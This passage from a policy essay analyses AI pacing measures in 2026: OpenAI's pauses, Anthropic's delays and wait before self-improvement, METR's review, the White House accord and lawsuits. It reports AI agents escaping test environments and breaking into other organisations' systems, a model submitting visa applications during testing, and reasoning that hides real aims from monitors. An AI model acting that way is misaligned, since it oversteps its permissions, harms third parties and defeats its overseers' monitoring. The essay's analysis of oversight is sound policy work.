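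The rule also depends on the monitors detecting suspicious behavior. They can read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this text does not always reveal a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes another safeguard, classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine both what the model did and what it wrote.

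The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a seventh of the six months the 2023 letter requested. At the growth rates used earlier for the two-year cap, effective compute rises by about 25 percent in 25 days. OpenAI will have lost less than that, because the August pause covered only part of its training and researchers could keep developing methods.

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI kept many jobs paused until it could move them to more secure environments, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment work. This gave safety research a small head start, which a uniform stop would not have done. The order in which OpenAI restarted work may therefore matter more than how long it stopped.

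In August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That is hard to reconcile with the four cases it had disclosed by the end of September, in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

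### Anthropic's late start and its speed limit

Anthropic announced on 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. By contrast, each of OpenAI's pauses followed a particular incident.

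The six-week delay is nearly half as long as the three-month American lead over China in public models. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But starting one model late is different from working more slowly, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. Ho's best guess is that methods improve tenfold each year, or about 30 percent in six weeks, so the delayed model should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained on time. The next model could still arrive on its original date. Anthropic would have to add a delay to every model to lower its rate of progress.

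Its second measure, intended to limit recursive self-improvement, does apply to every model. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so if the new model would make research g times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/g) days. The last column of this table shows how many times a year a model could help build its successor if building took no time.

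| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research 3 times as fast | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 9 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 20 days | 40 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 4 |

A 14-day wait currently delays each Anthropic model by only a few days, and it would still allow up to 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, which is an extraordinary rate. The longer waits would limit the number of rounds to roughly the rate at which Anthropic released new versions of Fable in the second half of 2026, and would therefore prevent an explosion in which AI systems redesign themselves every few days.

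Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because its competitors have not adopted one. If a law made them all wait 90 days, none would fall behind the others by waiting. The current version also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as capability research. But its wording lets safety researchers use a new model from the first day, two weeks before their colleagues.

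Amodei calls the wait experimental, and nobody outside Anthropic can enforce it. The company is now publicly listed, and its shareholders may object to delays that cost money. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a social purpose against profit, but that legal status doesn't oblige them to keep this promise.

### What evaluators found at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as he promised in September. The arrangement was at most eleven weeks old when he wrote this. METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, is a better indication of what outsiders can establish.

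Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

That reason becomes weaker with each new model. If safeguards prevent a model from causing harm, it can become more capable without much danger, but if it is safe only because its capabilities are limited, the people overseeing it have to watch how fast they grow. METR published its review about three months after the date it assessed, and at the growth rates used earlier, effective compute more than doubles in that time. Although the review was a transparency measure, it therefore provided some of the better evidence for the pace objection.

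METR could not establish that Anthropic's models were aligned. It was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how reassuring its conclusion can be. Suppose the chance that the risk was high was 20 percent before the review, and that the reviewers never raise false alarms. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 2 percent if their methods catch a high risk nine times out of ten, but only to 11 percent if they catch it half the time.

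The public version of the review left out some examples that METR had seen. These examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR at least told the public which way the missing evidence pointed. This is a useful compromise for people like Tomas, the virologist, who fear that full publication would help criminals and rivals. An evaluator can keep the details secret and still warn that the published account is too optimistic. The compromise works only if the evaluator is free to publish the warning, which in a voluntary arrangement depends on the company.

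### The White House accord

On 29 September, 16 days after rejecting a slowdown, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general, and that same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

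The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
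3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

Three of the accord's layers concern safer practice inside the company. Another, the third, brings in an outside auditor, which makes it a limited form of transparency, but none of the layers gives the public or the government a right to read the auditor's findings. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so a company could comply in full while doubling its pace. It also doesn't define a level of danger at which a company must stop.

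Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing the commitments. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and said the models' complexity made it very hard for anybody to come in and inspect them. METR's review suggests that inspection is difficult and sometimes inconclusive, but also shows that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has not published.

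Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the main criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), which is that the companies remain free to decide how broad and thorough their own oversight will be. An auditor can hardly fail a company that meets its own low standard. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the harm.

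Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a start, and the companies did add some detail in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the first deadlines:

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
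| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The six companies have pledged to hire auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. But the hiring deadline makes failure visible, because by New Year's Day anyone can meaningfully ask whether each company has hired an auditor, which wasn't possible in September.

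The deadlines came out of a meeting with a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force has told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning is stronger than the language in the accord, and the instruction to report addresses one of the gaps in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed, since the government would hear about accidents during testing.

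*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Congress has not regulated them either. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, an example of the complaint that AI now moves faster than legislators can. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asked for more than the White House's accord with industry provides. It calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a discussion of whether some capabilities should be off limits.

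### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei, who had proposed an agreement with China as the last of his three steps, praised it in his November essay.

If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. With a hotline, the Americans could quickly explain what had happened, and both sides could work to stop the agents.

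The hotline does not slow development, and it could not verify a limit on training because each government would report only what it chose to. Even the first stage of MIRI's draft treaty would require more, with the United States and China exchanging information about their data centres. The two governments may eventually agree to more. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their numbers of long-range missiles. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down calls for wider cooperation, despite the progress at the summit.

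### Amodei's five principles for a law

In September Amodei had left "adequate time" undefined. His November essay outlines a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments, which companies would have to carry out for their models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators with access like that of employees
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier as a whole.

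The first three would mainly inform people. They could slow a company down only if a bad result stopped it from continuing, as under Amodei's June proposal to let the government block a model that fails its tests. The last two would limit speed directly. Ines, the editor who wants openness without a slowdown, could vote for the first three and against the last two. Someone who objects only to the pace would value the first three for making the last two enforceable.

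The fourth principle is the more precise of the two limits, because a regulator can count 60 or 90 days. The regulator would still need access to the company's records to see when employees began using a new model for research. Embedded evaluators could provide that access.

Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every rule. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and accepts that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. To protect that advantage, Amodei supports three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security.

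Mowshowitz objects mainly to the strategy behind the essay. Amodei believes that Anthropic can improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts a responsible practice, good recruits choose it for that reason, and other companies copy the practice to compete. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He thinks the better practice isn't worth the faster race, because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

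The criticism is strong, partly because Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. The case for leading therefore depends on whether a leader's additional influence is worth the additional speed. Amodei gives examples of rivals copying good practices, but he has no measurement of the additional influence or the additional speed. What recruits say may also be unreliable evidence, because Mowshowitz suspects that some of them mention a safety practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

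He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that careful engineering solves most of the problems of today's systems. Like Yudkowsky and Lifland, he disagrees with Amodei about whether it will be enough for much more capable ones, and a two-week wait or a good audit cannot settle that question.

OpenAI's position is close to Anthropic's in principle. Altman endorsed pacing and embedded evaluators in September, and the company has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. But OpenAI also said in September that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company could consistently build such a system and then restrict how fast it uses it, but Altman gave no figure for the slower pace he endorsed.

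### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally allows competitors to slow down independently, even if they all do so. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delays were separate decisions, so they carry little legal risk. A joint promise to keep to the same limit is much riskier, which is why Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering safety talks.

According to the Associated Press, the subscribers who sued four AI companies on 18 September allege that the executives' public support for slowing AI is an illegal agreement of this kind. The claim looks weak on the public evidence. The executives agreed that progress should slow but didn't say by how much, and agreeing with a competitor's opinion is not necessarily a promise to act. Private messages between the companies could strengthen the claim. In the meantime, the suit may discourage cooperation, because any public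 endorsement of a slower pace could become evidence.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One reason for caution is that companies could use an exemption as cover for agreements that raise their profits without making anyone safer. Through guidance, which is more limited, regulators could explain which joint safety work they would not challenge, such as sharing information about accidents or agreeing on tests. The companies' regular meetings under the accord might then be fairly safe from antitrust action.

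But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, and they were the ones who sued in September. Regulators would also probably not approve in advance an agreement to improve products more slowly. The experts' preferred solution therefore suits the transparency measures better than the speed limits. Amodei's fourth and fifth principles would avoid the problem if Congress enacted them, but Trump opposes federal legislation.

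### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is a legal version of the conduct objection, because it concerns how the company ran its tests. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and that its inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. Almost all of these allegations would still stand if OpenAI had developed its models half as fast in the same insecure test environment, but the state would have had no such case if the company had worked at full speed in a secure one and described its practices accurately.

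Plaintiffs in a private class action make a similar complaint. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against computer hacking and argue that the company cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. If courts accept that argument, companies will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents, whatever the accord requires. Anthropic has warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

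Courts can make companies hand over documents they wouldn't release voluntarily, but they act after the harm and may take years. An injunction could require safer testing sooner, and it might slow OpenAI down as a side effect.

Haste may also have contributed to the carelessness. According to Duball's summary of a New York Times report, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the attack and the company ignored them. Executives had called for faster testing, according to company emails, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is accurate, a slower schedule might have given the staff time to fix the problem, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone listened to them. The evidence therefore supports both objections without showing that a slowdown alone would have been enough.

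### Has AI development slowed down?

No public measure shows slower progress since September. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the best models had scored under 1 percent in March. It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70 percent with the standard one. That month AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

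These results are better evidence of how capable AI has become than of how fast it is improving. A test on which models already get near-perfect scores can't measure much further progress, and there is no scale for comparing one famous proof with the previous one. The models behind the results also came mostly from decisions the companies made before they began to talk about pacing. Anthropic's late start will affect a model it has not yet released.

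Even a large slowdown would be hard to see at first. On the index that Raschka used, the best public score rose by at most 31 points between early September and early December, or about 10 a month. If progress slowed by half, the score would fall behind the old trend by about 5 points a month. After six months it would be about 30 points behind, and a single new model can add that much. Outsiders could easily mistake a slowdown for an ordinary gap between releases, or the reverse.

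The following evidence would settle the question much sooner:

- scores on difficult, private tests, taken at regular intervals and including unreleased models
- the planned and actual dates of each large training run, with the computing power it used
- how much faster AI makes each company's research, measured in the same way every month.

The first would show whether capabilities were rising more slowly, and the other two would help explain why. For example, a company might train less often but get more from each run because AI had found better methods. Chan and colleagues recommended collecting such measurements before any of these pauses took place.

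The companies already have most of this information or could collect it. The subscribers suing them may also need it, since they would normally have to show that an agreement gave them a worse product or a higher price. An evaluator inside Anthropic could check the six-week delay by comparing the planned start of training with the actual one, which nobody can do from public test scores.
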